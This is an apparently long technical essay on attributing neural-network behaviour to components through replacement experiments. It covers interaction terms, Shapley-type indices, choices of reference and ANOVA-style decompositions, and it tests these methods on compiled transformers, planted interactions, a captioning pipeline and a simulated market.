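*A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* (Ikram and VanderWeele, 2015) argues that this term, which some statisticians regard as a nuisance, can describe a real process. One of its examples is the clownfish. All clownfish are born male, and one male in a group becomes female. The males are the exposure, the female is the intermediate variable and offspring are the outcome. Neither males alone nor a female alone can produce offspring, so the total effect is again entirely interaction.

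Interpretability researchers can run a network on both prompts, record every activation and measure all four outputs directly. This gives them a large advantage over epidemiologists, who cannot find out how much aspirin an untreated patient would have taken under treatment without treating that patient.

### Curvature and the size of the interaction

How large INT can get depends on how far apart the two prompts put the model and how nonlinear the later layers are. Let Ψ(z) be the output as a function of the stream z just after M has written to it. Let δM = M(a) − M(a′) be the change in M's output between the prompts, δB the corresponding change in the bypass, and z′ the stream on prompt a′. The four runs evaluate Ψ at z′, z′ + δM, z′ + δB and z′ + δM + δB, which are the corners of a parallelogram. Points in between are

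g(s, t) = Ψ(z′ + s δM + t δB), with s and t between 0 and 1

PIE is the change in g as s goes from 0 to 1 while t is 0, and NIE is the same change while t is 1. INT is therefore the amount by which the effect of s changes as t goes from 0 to 1. Applying the fundamental theorem of calculus once in each variable turns this into an integral of the mixed second derivative over the unit square, and the chain rule then gives

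INT = δMᵀ H δB

Here H is the Hessian of Ψ, its matrix of second derivatives, averaged over the parallelogram. It follows that

|INT| ≤ ‖δM‖ × ‖δB‖ × K

where K is the largest spectral norm of the Hessian on the parallelogram, meaning the steepest curvature in any direction. The formula requires two continuous derivatives. Vaidvanathan and colleagues check that the usual parts of language models, such as softmax, normalisation layers and GELU activations, have them. A ReLU, which has a corner at zero, does not.

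In the product example, the Hessian is the same everywhere, with 0 on the diagonal and 1 off it. With δM = (2, 0) and δB = (0, 3), INT is 2 × 1 × 3 = 6, as in the table. K is 1, so the bound is also 6. The bound can be much looser. If the later layers summed the squares of the coordinates instead of multiplying the coordinates, K would be 2 and the bound 12, but INT would be 0 because M's contribution would not depend on the bypass.

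INT is also 0 whenever Ψ is affine, meaning a constant plus a weighted sum of the stream's coordinates. All second derivatives are then 0, and M adds the same amount to the output whatever the bypass carries. Ψ only has to be affine on the parallelogram, so a very nonlinear model can show almost no interaction between two similar prompts. Additive effects like those in the sum-of-squares example are one reason INT is usually 0 in small transformers compiled from written programs.

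A researcher could therefore bring the results of noising and denoising closer together by choosing nearly identical prompts. If the curvature stays the same, halving both δM and δB divides the bound by four, while the effects shrink only by about half. But similar prompts also hide components. If M has the same output on both prompts, δM is 0 and M scores 0 in either direction, however much the model's output depends on it. In the IOI task, induction heads help to track the repeated name. When the second prompt swaps the two names, it still contains a repetition, and none of the four induction heads ranks in the top 26 under noising. One of those heads ranks second when the second prompt has no repeated name.

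### Zeros, averages, other prompts and fitted constants

The choice of reference changes both the size of the effects and their ranking. Li and Janson (2024) measured this for every attention head and MLP in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They scored each edit by the loss it added, and compared five standard references with the fitted constant, a method they call optimal ablation.

| Reference | Loss from the fitted constant as a share of loss from this reference (median component) | Rank correlation with the paired prompt |
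|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Value from a random prompt of the task | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Average over prompts with other names | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Average over prompts of the task | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Value from a paired prompt with other names | 88.9% | 1 |
| Fitted constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, spoofing rather than loss of information caused about 89% of the damage from zeros and 82% of the damage from a random prompt. Only 26 of the 144 heads are in the known circuit, so the median component probably matters little for this task, and the shares may differ for the heads that researchers care about most.

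The paired prompt comes closest to the fitted constant, but it changes only the names in the original sentence, so the replacement value can still carry information about the input. Li and Janson call this partial ablation. This method also needs a sensible partner for each prompt, which is easy to write for IOI but may be impossible for more general behaviour.

Fitted constants make interaction terms harder to compute and interpret. The best constant for a component depends on which other components are missing, and Li and Janson found it intractable to refit the constants for every candidate circuit in a step-by-step search. Refitting also changes what a pair term means. When a and b are both missing, the constants that are best for each separately are still available, so refitting cannot raise the joint loss. If harm counts as positive, refitting therefore cannot raise the pair term either,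 and part of any negative interaction may come from the refitting itself.

Fitted constants have not replaced the older references. Two 2026 studies of GPT-2 small used values from other prompts. Vaidvanathan and colleagues chose them because no input produces an average activation, so with an average there is no second run to restore from, and PIE and INT are undefined. They are undefined for a fitted constant for the same reason.

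### Comparing a swap with a deletion

The other study treats the disagreement between references as a measurement. Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, replace a component's output in two ways, once with its output on a donor prompt and once with zeros. For each kind of replacement they compute an interchange-Sobol index:

ST = average of (Y − Y_edited)² / (2 × variance of Y)

The average and the variance in this ratio are both over prompts. The ratio's form comes from Ilya Sobol's work on sensitivity analysis. If a model's inputs vary independently and the edit redraws one of them at random, the ratio is the share of the output's variance that involves that input, alone or in interaction with others. Squaring the changes also stops positive and negative ones from cancelling, as they can in an average drop.

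The score is the swap index minus the zero index. For example, suppose a component adds a number c to the output, with mean μ and variance σ² across prompts, and nothing downstream interacts with it. Setting c to zero changes the output by c, whose mean square is μ² + σ². Swapping in the value from an independent prompt changes the output by the difference between two draws, whose mean square is 2σ². The swap therefore does more damage when σ² is greater than μ², that is, when the standard deviation of the component's contribution exceeds the size of its mean. Guo and colleagues call a component a content channel if swapping it does more damage than deleting it, and a substrate if deleting it does more damage.

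The experiment covered 24 components of GPT-2 small, the attention and MLP parts of each of its 12 layers, with edits only at the last token of the prompt. Each task had 500 prompt pairs, and each donor was one of the ten prompts most similar to the original in output score and in each layer's direct contribution. On factual recall, the first layer's MLP had a swap index 2.31 times its zero index, a difference of 0.103. It ranked first by the swap index but 9th by the zero index, 11th by direct contribution to the logits and 13th by a gradient-based method. When that MLP's output for "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" was replaced with its output for "Cologne Carnival can be found in", the correct answer fell from first place to 95th.

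The MLP's output seems to carry mostly the relation (such as being owned by, or being located in). In further swaps, its swap index was 0.214 when the donor had a different subject and a different relation, 0.172 when the donor shared the subject, and 0.081 when it shared the relation. Attention in the tenth layer had the opposite pattern, and its index fell from 0.067 to 0.014 when the donor shared the subject. These roles depend on the task. On IOI, the first MLP was a substrate, and the late attention layers had the largest positive differences.

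Guo and colleagues then kept only that first MLP and the tenth layer's attention and set the other 22 components to zero. This is equivalent to restoring two components to a fully replaced model. Accuracy was 70.0%, compared with 57.4% when they kept the two components ranked highest by the zero index. This is fairly good evidence that the swap ranking is useful, because the test used a different direction and a different reference from the swaps.

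Another of their checks is weaker. They repeated the comparison with averages in place of zeros and again found a positive difference for the first MLP, of 0.067, but almost any component would show one. In the simple case above, replacing c with its average gives an average squared change of σ², which is always less than the 2σ² from a swap. The result was not quite guaranteed, because matched donors resemble the original more than random ones do.

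Li and Janson treat the extra damage from inserting another prompt's value as contamination to be minimised. Guo and colleagues treat much the same effect as evidence that later layers use what the component carries, since false information could hardly do damage if those layers ignored it. Both interpretations can be right, because a researcher who wants to know how well the model could do without a component should minimise the extra damage, while one who wants to know what information the component passes on should measure it.

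### The objection from unnatural states

Critics of replacement methods object that an edit may put the model in a state it never reaches in normal use, so its behaviour there may be poor evidence of how it normally works. This can happen through spoofing. Li and Janson note that conflicting information can make later activations incoherent, and that the later layers were not trained to handle such activations.

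The same dispute arose earlier over input features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish two rules for replacing a feature. The first draws a value regardless of the other features, and the second draws one that fits them. A loan application might state an age of 9 under the first rule but not the second. The two rules agree only when the features are independent, and Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of such assumptions.

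The second rule can hardly be applied inside a network. A component's output is a fixed function of its input, so only the original value is fully consistent with the rest of the run. Any replacement that changes this value creates some mismatch, which researchers can only try to keep small.

In the two-prompt experiment, the mismatch affects only the two mixed runs, because Y(a) and Y(a′) come from ordinary runs. Suppose it lowers the output of each mixed run by e. Then NIE rises by e, PIE falls by e, and INT rises by 2e, while the total effect stays the same. The mismatch would therefore look like mutual dependence between the component and the rest of the model. A negative INT is harder to explain this way, because a mismatch of this kind would raise INT.

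Researchers can choose replacements that fit better and test whether the fit matters. Guo and colleagues varied how closely the donors matched, from the single nearest prompt to a random one, and their main rankings on factual recall stayed stable. They also discard any component whose index exceeds 1, because a true Sobol index cannot exceed 1. This excluded 3 of 72 cases, all in the first layer and none on factual recall. The check catches only gross failures, because an edit could put the model in a very strange state and still change the output only slightly. The limit of 1 also depends on replacements being drawn at random, so it is only a rule of thumb when components are set to zero.

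The justification for optimal ablation is different. It measures how well the model could do without the component, which is well defined even if the fitted constant never occurs in a normal run. However, this may differ from what the component does when it is present.

Researchers in causal inference have had a similar argument about the pure direct effect. Robins and Richardson report that some consider it unscientific, because no experiment on the treatment and the intermediate variable can test a claim about it without further assumptions. Robins and Richardson show that the effect becomes testable if the treatment has separate parts that an experimenter could change independently. In an earlier example of this kind from Pearl, a manufacturer wants to know whether a drug would still work if it were redesigned to stop causing headaches. The mixed state then describes the redesigned drug.

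The objection that replacement puts a model into unnatural states does not apply when an engineer plans to delete a layer to make the model faster, because users will get the model with zeros in that layer. The objection is strongest when a researcher uses edited runs to explain how the unedited model works. In that case, a result that holds for several references and in both directions deserves more trust than one that depends on a single choice. However, backup components and components that need a partner will fail this test for reasons unrelated to unnatural states.

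## Ways of dividing interaction terms among components

Researchers usually want one number per component so that they can rank the components. A ranking helps them choose which heads to study, which module to repair or which layer to delete, and it is far shorter than a full list of interaction terms. In economics too, Weitze explains, attribution is appealing because people hope it will reduce a complex causal system to one number per cause, such as each advertisement's part in the effect of a campaign.

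If all interaction terms of order 2 or more were 0, the single effects would provide this list. Otherwise, the researcher has to decide how to credit effects that belong to several components. One option is to divide every shared term among its components. Another is to report some shared terms separately, but the researcher still has to decide what to do with the rest.

### Equal shares

Replacing components one after another credits each interaction term to the member that comes last. In a random order, all members of a set T are equally likely to come last, so each receives 1/|T| of the term on average. A component's average credit is therefore

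φ(i) = Σ I(T) / |T|, summed over all sets T that contain i

This is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for cooperative games. For the earlier system, max(A, B) + A × C, with its pair terms of +1 for A and B and −1 for A and C, the scores are

φ(A) = 1 + ½ − ½ = 1

φ(B) = 0 + ½ = ½

φ(C) = 1 − ½ = ½

The Shapley values in this system add up to the joint drop of 2. Unlike the single-component scores, they are the same for removal and restoration, because reversing any order of removal gives an order of restoration in which each component gets the same credit.

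However, B and C now look alike, although B is only a backup for A and C works only when A is present. An engineer who wants to delete one component should choose B, but can't tell that from the scores.

Dividing the interaction of −2.5 logits equally between the two groups of heads in GPT-2 small gives the circuit a score of 3.50 and the other heads a score of 0.18. The 0.18 is the average of the other heads' contributions with the circuit intact (+1.44) and without it (−1.08), so their low score doesn't mean that they hardly matter.

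In *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2023) conclude that Shapley values are generally not enough to determine whether a prediction model has separate effects or complex interactions, because different functions can have the same Shapley values. An input can even score 0 while taking part in several interactions, because interactions with opposite signs can cancel.

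### The axioms behind the Shapley value

Four requirements lead to equal shares and to no other rule:

- Linearity: if the output is a weighted sum of parts, each component's score is the same weighted sum of its scores for the parts.
- Dummy: a component that adds the same amount to the drop whatever else has been replaced scores that amount.
- Anonymity: renaming the components does not change their scores.
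- Efficiency: the scores add up to the drop from replacing every component.

Gevaert and Saeys give a short proof that starts with a system whose drop is 1 if the edited set contains all of some set R, and 0 otherwise. Its only nonzero interaction term is I(R) = 1. Components outside R never affect the drop, so they score 0 by the dummy axiom. The members of R are interchangeable, so anonymity gives them equal scores, and efficiency makes each score 1/|R|. Any table of drops is a weighted sum of the tables for such systems, with the interaction terms as weights. By linearity, each component's score is therefore the sum of I(R)/|R| over all sets R that contain it.

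Efficiency is the most debatable of the four for neural networks. The Banzhaf value gives it up and averages a component's effect over all subsets of the other components, weighting each subset equally. Each member of T then receives I(T)/2^(|T|−1). For max(A, B, C), where the triple term is 1 and all others are 0, each component has a Banzhaf value of ¼ and a Shapley value of ⅓. The Banzhaf values sum to only ¾ of the joint drop, but merging two components preserves their total, which is an advantage because researchers choose how finely to divide a model. If B and C become one component, its Banzhaf value is ½, the sum of the two old values. Its Shapley value is also ½, although the old ones summed to ⅔.

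### Keeping pairs

A researcher can reasonably attribute part of a model's behaviour to a pair of components, although Gevaert and Saeys point out that it would make little sense to pay the players of a game and then pay each pair of players again. An interaction index of order k scores every set of up to k components. If k is at least 2, the four axioms, extended to sets, no longer determine a unique rule, and the available indices differ in how they treat terms of order above k.

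*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) leaves every term below order k unchanged and divides each term above order k equally among its subsets of size k. At order 2, components keep their single effects and pairs receive everything else. The index can detect interactions due to negation when it is applied to the words of a film review. In a sentence ending "won't be disappointed", one such interaction accounted for 78% of the total change in a classifier's score.

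*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) chooses the scores that best predict the value of every subset, using a weighted fit that must match the total exactly. Bordt and von Luxburg's n-Shapley values start from Shapley values, add interactions one order at a time and correct the lower-order scores to keep the total fixed. Their pair scores at order 2 come from the older Shapley interaction index, which adds pair scores to the full Shapley values without correcting for the overlap.

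The formulas give the following shares of a single high-order term of size 1, when the index stops at pairs.

| Index | Order-3 term: each component | Order-3 term: each pair | Order-4 term: each component | Order-4 term: each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | −1/5 | 3/10 |
| n-Shapley | −1/6 | 1/2 | −1/4 | 1/3 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |

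With three components and an order-3 term, the Shapley interaction index gives out a total of 2.5, while the other indices give out exactly 1. Dhamdhere and colleagues also object to negative shares. In the function x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c x₁x₂x₃, every input contributes 1 by itself, but correcting the Shapley interaction index for overlap leaves each input with 1 − c/6, which is negative if c is above 6. (The paper has 1 − c/3, but the scores would then not add up to the total.)

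Tsai and colleagues reply with a case in which Shapley-Taylor does badly. Eleven people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person contributes 1, and each pair loses 0.2 through poor cooperation. The group's total is 11 − 55 × 0.2 = 0, and one person alone also produces 0, so every Shapley-Taylor score up to order 2 is 0. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.191, close to the example's original values of 1 and −0.2.

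But Faith-Shap can hide interactions too. Suppose a system works as long as at least two of its three components do. Each component's single effect is 0, each pair term is +1 and the triple term is −2. Shapley-Taylor gives each component 0 and each pair ⅓, while Faith-Shap gives each component ⅓ and each pair 0. Someone reading the Faith-Shap scores could conclude that the components act independently and each contribute a third of the output.

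Bordt and von Luxburg prove that Shapley-Taylor, Faith-Shap and n-Shapley values of order k all equal the interaction terms when there are no terms above order k. The A, B, C system has no triple term, so all three indices recover its terms exactly at order 2. If the indices disagree on measured drops, the cause must be higher-order terms or estimation errors.

### A signal that no pair carries

Three-way XOR is an extreme case. Its output is 1 if an odd number of its three binary inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) starts with all three inputs replaced by random bits and then restores the original values. If even one input is still random, the average output is ½ whatever the others are. Restoring one or two inputs therefore leaves the average at ½, and restoring all three moves it to 0 or 1. Every single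 and pair term is 0, and the triple term is +½ or −½.

Aghilar and colleagues conclude that a single signed score per pair cannot represent three-way cooperation. In their theorem, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap give every pair 0 when computed up to order 3, while the Shapley interaction index gives each pair ±¼, which looks like an ordinary pair effect. An index that stops at pairs and still matches the total must include the triple term in its lower-order terms, so at order 2 Shapley-Taylor gives each pair ±1/6 and Faith-Shap gives each pair ±¼.

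The zeros also depend on the direction of replacement. If the researcher starts from the intact function, randomising any one input moves the average output to ½, and all seven removal terms are nonzero, as they were for the chain A × B × C. The zeros depend on averaging over random bits too. With original inputs of 1, 1, 1 and a fixed reference of 0, 0, 0, the restoration terms are 1 for each input, −2 for each pair and 4 for the triple. The theorem is still a good reason not to stop at pairs, but a pair coefficient of 0 means little unless the researcher also reports the reference and direction.

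### Averaging over references

Fixing one reference makes every term depend on that choice. Functional ANOVA (short for analysis of variance) instead averages over a distribution. Let X and Y be the outputs of two components on a random prompt, with means μ and ν, and let x and y be their outputs on the prompt under study. Suppose the later layers multiply the two, so f = xy. With a fixed reference (a, b), restoration splits the output into

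xy = ab + (x − a)b + a(y − b) + (x − a)(y − b)

where the last term is the pair term. The removal pair term is the same with its sign reversed.

For independent X and Y, functional ANOVA applies the same alternating sums to conditional averages of f:

xy = μν + (x − μ)ν + μ(y − ν) + (x − μ)(y − ν)

For f = xy, averaging gives the same result as a fixed reference at the means, because xy is linear in each component's output separately. The results differ for f = x²y. The pair term is (x² − μ²)(y − ν) with the means as the reference, but averaging replaces μ² with the average of X², which is larger by the variance of X.

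Independence also makes the terms of functional ANOVA uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of f, which Sobol indices rely on. But two heads that read the same prompt are rarely independent. In *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) extend the method to dependent inputs by requiring each term to be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller subset of its inputs. They give an explicit basis for the terms, but they assume continuous inputs whose joint probability density stays above some positive minimum throughout the allowed ranges. The outputs of network components may well violate this assumption, since some combinations may never occur on any prompt.

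MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris (2023), in *Generalized Wick Decompositions*, handle dependence in another way. Their method generalises the Wick product, a way of decomposing products of random variables, to any function. For f = xy it gives

xy = E[XY] + (x − μ)ν + μ(y − ν) + [(x − μ)(y − ν) − Cov(X, Y)]

where E[XY] is the average product and Cov(X, Y) is the covariance. The pair term is now the part of the interaction that the usual relationship between X and Y does not already explain, and its average over the distribution is always 0.

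For example, suppose both components output 0 on the same half of all prompts and 2 on the other half. Both means are 1 and the covariance is 1. On a prompt where x = y = 2, the output is 4, and the methods divide it as follows.

| Reference | Constant | x | y | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Fixed at the means (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Values from a random prompt, terms averaged | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
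| Wick decomposition | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

All four rows add up to 4, but the pair term ranges from 0 to 4. The Wick term is 0 although the later layers multiply, because xy equals x + y on every prompt that occurs, so the distribution contains no evidence of an interaction. If a new prompt gives x = 2 and y = 0, the Wick pair term becomes −2. MacLeod and colleagues hope to use such changes to detect when a deployed model is working in an unfamiliar way, and measuring relative to normal behaviour helps with that. A researcher who wants to know whether the later layers multiply should instead use a fixed reference, or replacements that break the usual relationship between x and y.

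### Single scores or separate terms

Single scores are easiest to defend when a researcher must divide a total or needs a shortlist for closer study. They are also less affected by noise in high-order terms. Bordt and von Luxburg tested how well they could estimate interactions in a checkerboard function, which has a single interaction of a chosen order. They could measure a three-way interaction precisely but could only detect a seven-way one, because estimating it precisely would have taken prohibitively many samples. With too few samples, false lower-order effects also appeared, so a full list of terms can contain interactions that do not exist.

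A model with a long list of interaction terms can still be easy to understand. Bordt and von Luxburg found strong high-order interactions in nearest-neighbour classifiers, which predict from the most similar training examples. Showing those examples can explain the prediction.

The argument for separate terms is strongest when someone plans to edit the model. In the A, B, C system, adding Shapley values predicts the right drop for replacing A alone or B and C together, but is wrong by ½ for the other four partial edits. The single and pair terms predict the right drop for all six. In *Attributing to interactions with GCPD and GWPD*, MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris write that researchers who do not measure interactions are assuming they are 0. They suggest checking this by comparing the joint effect of a set with the sum of its single effects, which takes little compute but would miss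 interactions that cancel.

The highest order of interaction term to include has to be determined by experiment. Ferrere and colleagues found that terms of orders 1 and 2 often captured most of the variance in models trained on tabular data. This is encouraging, but attention heads may behave differently because they feed into one another and can act as backups.

Aghilar and colleagues propose a compromise with three numbers per component, based on its smallest effect, its largest effect and its effect when restored alone. Redundancy is the effect when restored alone minus the smallest effect, and synergy is the largest effect minus the effect when restored alone. In the A, B, C system, B has a redundancy of 1 and a synergy of 0, and C has the reverse, so these numbers distinguish two components that the Shapley value does not.

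In a test on ten heads from the IOI circuit in GPT-2, covering all 1,024 subsets, the contribution of head 9.6 (head 6 in layer 9) ranged from −1.21 to +0.19 logits, depending on the state of the other nine heads. Such a range shows that a component's effect varies, but not which other components are responsible. Because it uses the extremes, it may also give too much weight to a state that rarely matters.

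A supplement that needs fewer runs is to report each component's single effect together with its gain when restored alone. These two numbers also distinguish B from C. If the system has no interaction terms above order 2, their average equals the Shapley value, because the single effect leaves out every pair term and the gain includes each one in full. Measuring both for n components takes 2n + 2 runs, or 290 runs per prompt for all the heads of GPT-2 small. If the averages do not add up to the joint drop, the system contains interactions of order 3 or higher.

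## Tests in systems whose correct components are known

Interaction terms add up to the joint drop whatever the measurements are, so a matching total cannot confirm that an attribution is right. In a trained model, researchers rarely have anything else to check it against. When somebody wrote the program, planted the effects or built the simulator, researchers can compare an attribution with how the system actually works. They may also be able to replace a component with a true map, a function known to be correct, and measure how much the component's errors reduce performance.

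### Transformers compiled from written programs

Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a working transformer, so its users know in advance what every part of the model does. Researchers use these models to test methods for finding circuits. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured INT, the part of a component's effect that depends on the state of the rest of the model, in all 129 Tracr programs in the InterpBench benchmark. In 99 programs, the size of INT was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of prompts. In the other 30, INT was 0 in nearly half of the cases where patching the component changed the output.

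The cause is the way Tracr stores information. It gives each program variable its own coordinates in the residual stream, at right angles to the others, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Suppose a component writes the variable u, the bypass carries v, and separate operations read the two. The output is then f(u) + g(v). With primes for the values on the second prompt,

INT = [f(u) + g(v)] − [f(u) + g(v′)] − [f(u′) + g(v)] + [f(u′) + g(v′)] = 0

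This is true however nonlinear f and g are. INT can have a different value only if one operation takes as input both the component's output and something else that differs between the prompts.

Comparing two counts is an operation of this kind. Suppose a program outputs 1 if a prompt has more *x*'s than *y*'s, and 0 otherwise. The component counts the *x*'s, and the bypass carries the number of *y*'s. The original prompt has three *x*'s and one *y*, so the program outputs 1. The second prompt has one *x* and three *y*'s, so it outputs 0. The two mixed runs compare 3 with 3 and 1 with 1, so both output 0. INT is therefore 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, and the component scores 1 under noising but 0 under denoising.

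In the 99 programs without interactions, noising and denoising give every component the same score, so assuming additive effects causes no error there. In GPT-2 small, however, noising and denoising can rank heads very differently. Vaidvanathan and colleagues conclude that benchmarks of compiled models probably do not reflect the interactions in real transformers. There is also little reason for a compiler to produce backup heads, which are among the components that single effects most often fail to reveal. A benchmark could reduce this problem by reporting results separately for the 30 programs with interactions.

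Even in a compiled model, whether effects add up depends on how the researcher divides the model. Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, used Tracr to compile two programs that detect the letter A followed by the letter B, and ran each on all 243 possible inputs. Tracr creates a coordinate for the finished detector, and an additive model that included this coordinate predicted the detector's value perfectly. An additive model limited to the earlier coordinates, which record the previous letter and the current one, explained only about half of the variance. Adding products of pairs of these coordinates restored the perfect fit and identified the correct product, "previous letter is A" times "current letter is B".

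We should expect the figure of one half. If each of three letters is equally likely at each position, the detector is 1 with probability 1/9, so its variance is 1/9 × 8/9 = 8/81. The best additive prediction gives each letter a weight of 1/3, and its variance is 2 × 1/9 × 2/9 = 4/81, which is half of 8/81.

Erramilli also tested whether the model used the reconstructed detector. He set the detector's coordinates to zero in the final residual stream, just before the output, and then wrote in a reconstruction made from the two letters. He scored the edited model by R², the share of the output's variance that it still explained.

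| Edit to the detector's coordinates | R², numeric program | R², true/false program |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Set to zero | about −0.05 | −0.51 |
| Additive reconstruction | about 0.55 | about 0.55 |
| Reconstruction with pair products | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An R² below 0 means the output is less accurate than always guessing the average. The second program stores "true" and "false" in separate coordinates, and one of them is always on in normal use. Setting both to zero puts the model in a state that never normally occurs, so the very low score reflects the edit more than the detector's importance. This is an example of the objection about unnatural states, and the program is simple enough that we can see exactly what went wrong.

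### Planted interactions

Erramilli also built an artificial system with 64 candidate components, only a few of which do anything. The experimenter pushes chosen components by set amounts along fixed directions, which is a more general edit than replacement. If aᵢ is the amount for component i, the change in output, divided by the overall size of the push, is

Σ aᵢ xᵢ + Σ aᵢ aⱼ Γᵢⱼ

where the second sum runs over pairs. If every aᵢ is 0 or 1, the x's correspond to single effects and the Γ's to pair terms, apart from the sign. There are 64 + 2,016 = 2,080 possible terms, and Erramilli made four of them nonzero. Two were ordinary single effects. One was an interaction between components with no effects of their own, and one was a pair that imitated redundancy or self-repair.

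With 256 measurements and little noise, a method that included pair terms found the planted pairs and predicted new combinations of pushes almost perfectly. Every additive method had an R² below 0.5, including one that measured each component's single effect directly and one that rescaled gradients to match larger pushes. More data would not have helped the additive methods, because no weighted sum of single effects can produce a response that appears only when two components change together.

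The pairwise method passed Erramilli's thresholds (an R² of at least 0.95 and at least 99% of the planted pairs found) with 64 of the 256 measurements for the smaller of two push sizes and 72 for the larger. Testing every pair separately would have taken 2,016 measurements.

Finding the right pairs was easier than predicting their effects. With 96 measurements of the larger push, the method still identified the pairs when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.2, but its predictions were reliable only when that figure was 0.05 or lower. Another version, which estimated the pair terms from curvature measurements and left out the single effects, also found the right pairs, but its R² was only 0.36 for the smaller push and 0.60 for the larger. A researcher could therefore identify the interacting components correctly and still be badly wrong about the effect of editing them.

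An important limit of the test is that the planted response is exactly quadratic. It contains no interactions above order 2, so a pairwise model was certain to be able to represent it. Its curvature is also the same everywhere, so a measurement at the starting point gives the exact pair term for a push of any size. In a transformer, the curvature can change over the course of the push.

The method also benefited from having the right components to choose from and very few nonzero terms to find. Erramilli acknowledges that natural mechanisms may not offer these advantages. The result is good evidence that additive methods fail when pairs matter, and that a pairwise method can work from few measurements when no other method does. A harder test would be to plant a three-way term as well and check whether the pairwise method's errors on new combinations reveal it.

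### Human corrections in a captioning pipeline

Planted effects let a researcher check an attribution, but they do not show how much a faulty component reduces a system's performance. Measuring that requires someone to supply correct outputs. Parikh and Zitnick replaced parts of computer vision systems with human input in 2011. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) used the same idea in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* to decide which part of a system to improve.

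Their system wrote captions for photographs in three steps. A visual detector listed words for what the photograph showed, a language model composed 500 likely captions from those words without access to the photograph, and a reranker chose the best caption. Paid online workers corrected the output of one step, and the rest of the system ran on the corrected version. When workers corrected several steps, those at each later step saw what the system produced after the earlier corrections, so the human replacement for a step was a function of that step's input rather than a fixed output.

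Other workers then judged the captions for 1,000 photographs.

| Steps corrected | Satisfactory captions | Average rating, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 3.517 |
| Visual detector | 68.0% | 3.831 |
| Language model | 59.3% | 3.572 |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 3.973 |
| All three | 86.9% | 4.264 |

The designers had expected the detector to be the best part to improve, but correcting the reranker helped more.

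True maps usually raise the score, so it is easier to use gains, which are drops with the sign reversed. The interaction terms change sign too, so a positive term now means that corrections raise the score more together than separately. In satisfactory captions, the separate gains are 10.2, 1.5 and 15.8 percentage points, which sum to 27.5. The joint gain is 29.1, so the interaction terms add up to +1.6 points. In average rating, the separate gains sum to 0.825 and the joint gain is 0.747, so the terms add up to −0.078. The same corrections appear to reinforce each other on the first scale and overlap on the second. Both differences are small and have no published margins of error, so I would not read much into either sign. We also cannot tell which steps interact without results for two corrected steps at a time.

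Correcting only the detector's list of activities lowered the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 57.1%. Nushi and colleagues attribute this to the language model, which often could not form a sensible caption from the corrected words. In one case, workers removed a computer that the detector had wrongly listed for a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. The language model assigned a low probability to such a bear and produced a worse caption, which described a person instead.

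Human corrections only approximate a true map. The workers reranked only the top ten captions, and for 19.2% of the photographs most workers found no suitable caption among them. The method also requires outputs that people can read, so it cannot be applied to the vectors inside a transformer.

If nobody can supply correct outputs, engineers can check whether each component breaks a rule about how its outputs may change. *SETA* (Chowdhury and D'Souza, 2026) does this for a pipeline of neural networks by altering the pipeline's input. For example, adding fog to a photograph should not make an object detector report new objects. A component's score is the share of system failures in which it broke its own rule. The score does not show how much repairing that component would help. If a detector's mistakes cause the next network to break its rule too, both get high scores, even though repairing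 the detector alone might be enough. The method also misses a network that gives the same wrong answer with and without fog, because that network breaks no rule.

### Perfect modules in a simulated market

Alzahrani had more exact ground truth, because his simulator records the market's hidden regime. Giving the scenario generator the true regime changed the Sharpe ratio by only +0.041 ± 0.153. He then gave the true regime to every version of the agent and changed other parts one at a time.

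Only bypassing the generator recovered the lost performance. Alzahrani instead gave the optimiser scenarios drawn from past returns in the same regime, and over ten paired runs the Sharpe ratio rose from 0.465 to 1.141. The benchmark, a policy that is given the regime and holds a suitable portfolio for each one, scored 1.023. The bypass recovered 121% of the gap between the original system and the benchmark. The figure can exceed 100% because the benchmark uses a simpler measure of risk and is not an upper limit. Removing the cap on trading lowered the ratio by 0.09, and drawing 4,096 scenarios instead of 512 lowered it by 0.03.

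Past returns are a nearly perfect generator in this market because the distribution of returns within each regime never changes. That distribution might change in a real market, so the size of the gain may be different there.

The optimiser takes three inputs from the scenarios: the average returns, the covariances between assets, and the scenarios themselves, which include the extreme losses and show how assets fall together. In a separate experiment with six paired runs, Alzahrani took each input from either the generator or past returns, in all eight combinations. The interaction terms below follow from the published gains by inclusion-exclusion.

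| Taken from past returns | Sharpe ratio | Gain, with 95% margin | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.635 | | |
| Covariances | 0.634 | −0.001 ± 0.001 | −0.001 |
| Averages | 0.655 | +0.020 ± 0.206 | +0.020 |
| Scenarios | 0.713 | +0.079 ± 0.066 | +0.079 |
| Averages, covariances | 0.654 | +0.020 ± 0.212 | +0.001 |
| Scenarios, covariances | 0.714 | +0.079 ± 0.066 | +0.001 |
| Averages, scenarios | 0.856 | +0.221 ± 0.160 | +0.122 |
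| All three | 0.853 | +0.218 ± 0.164 | −0.004 |

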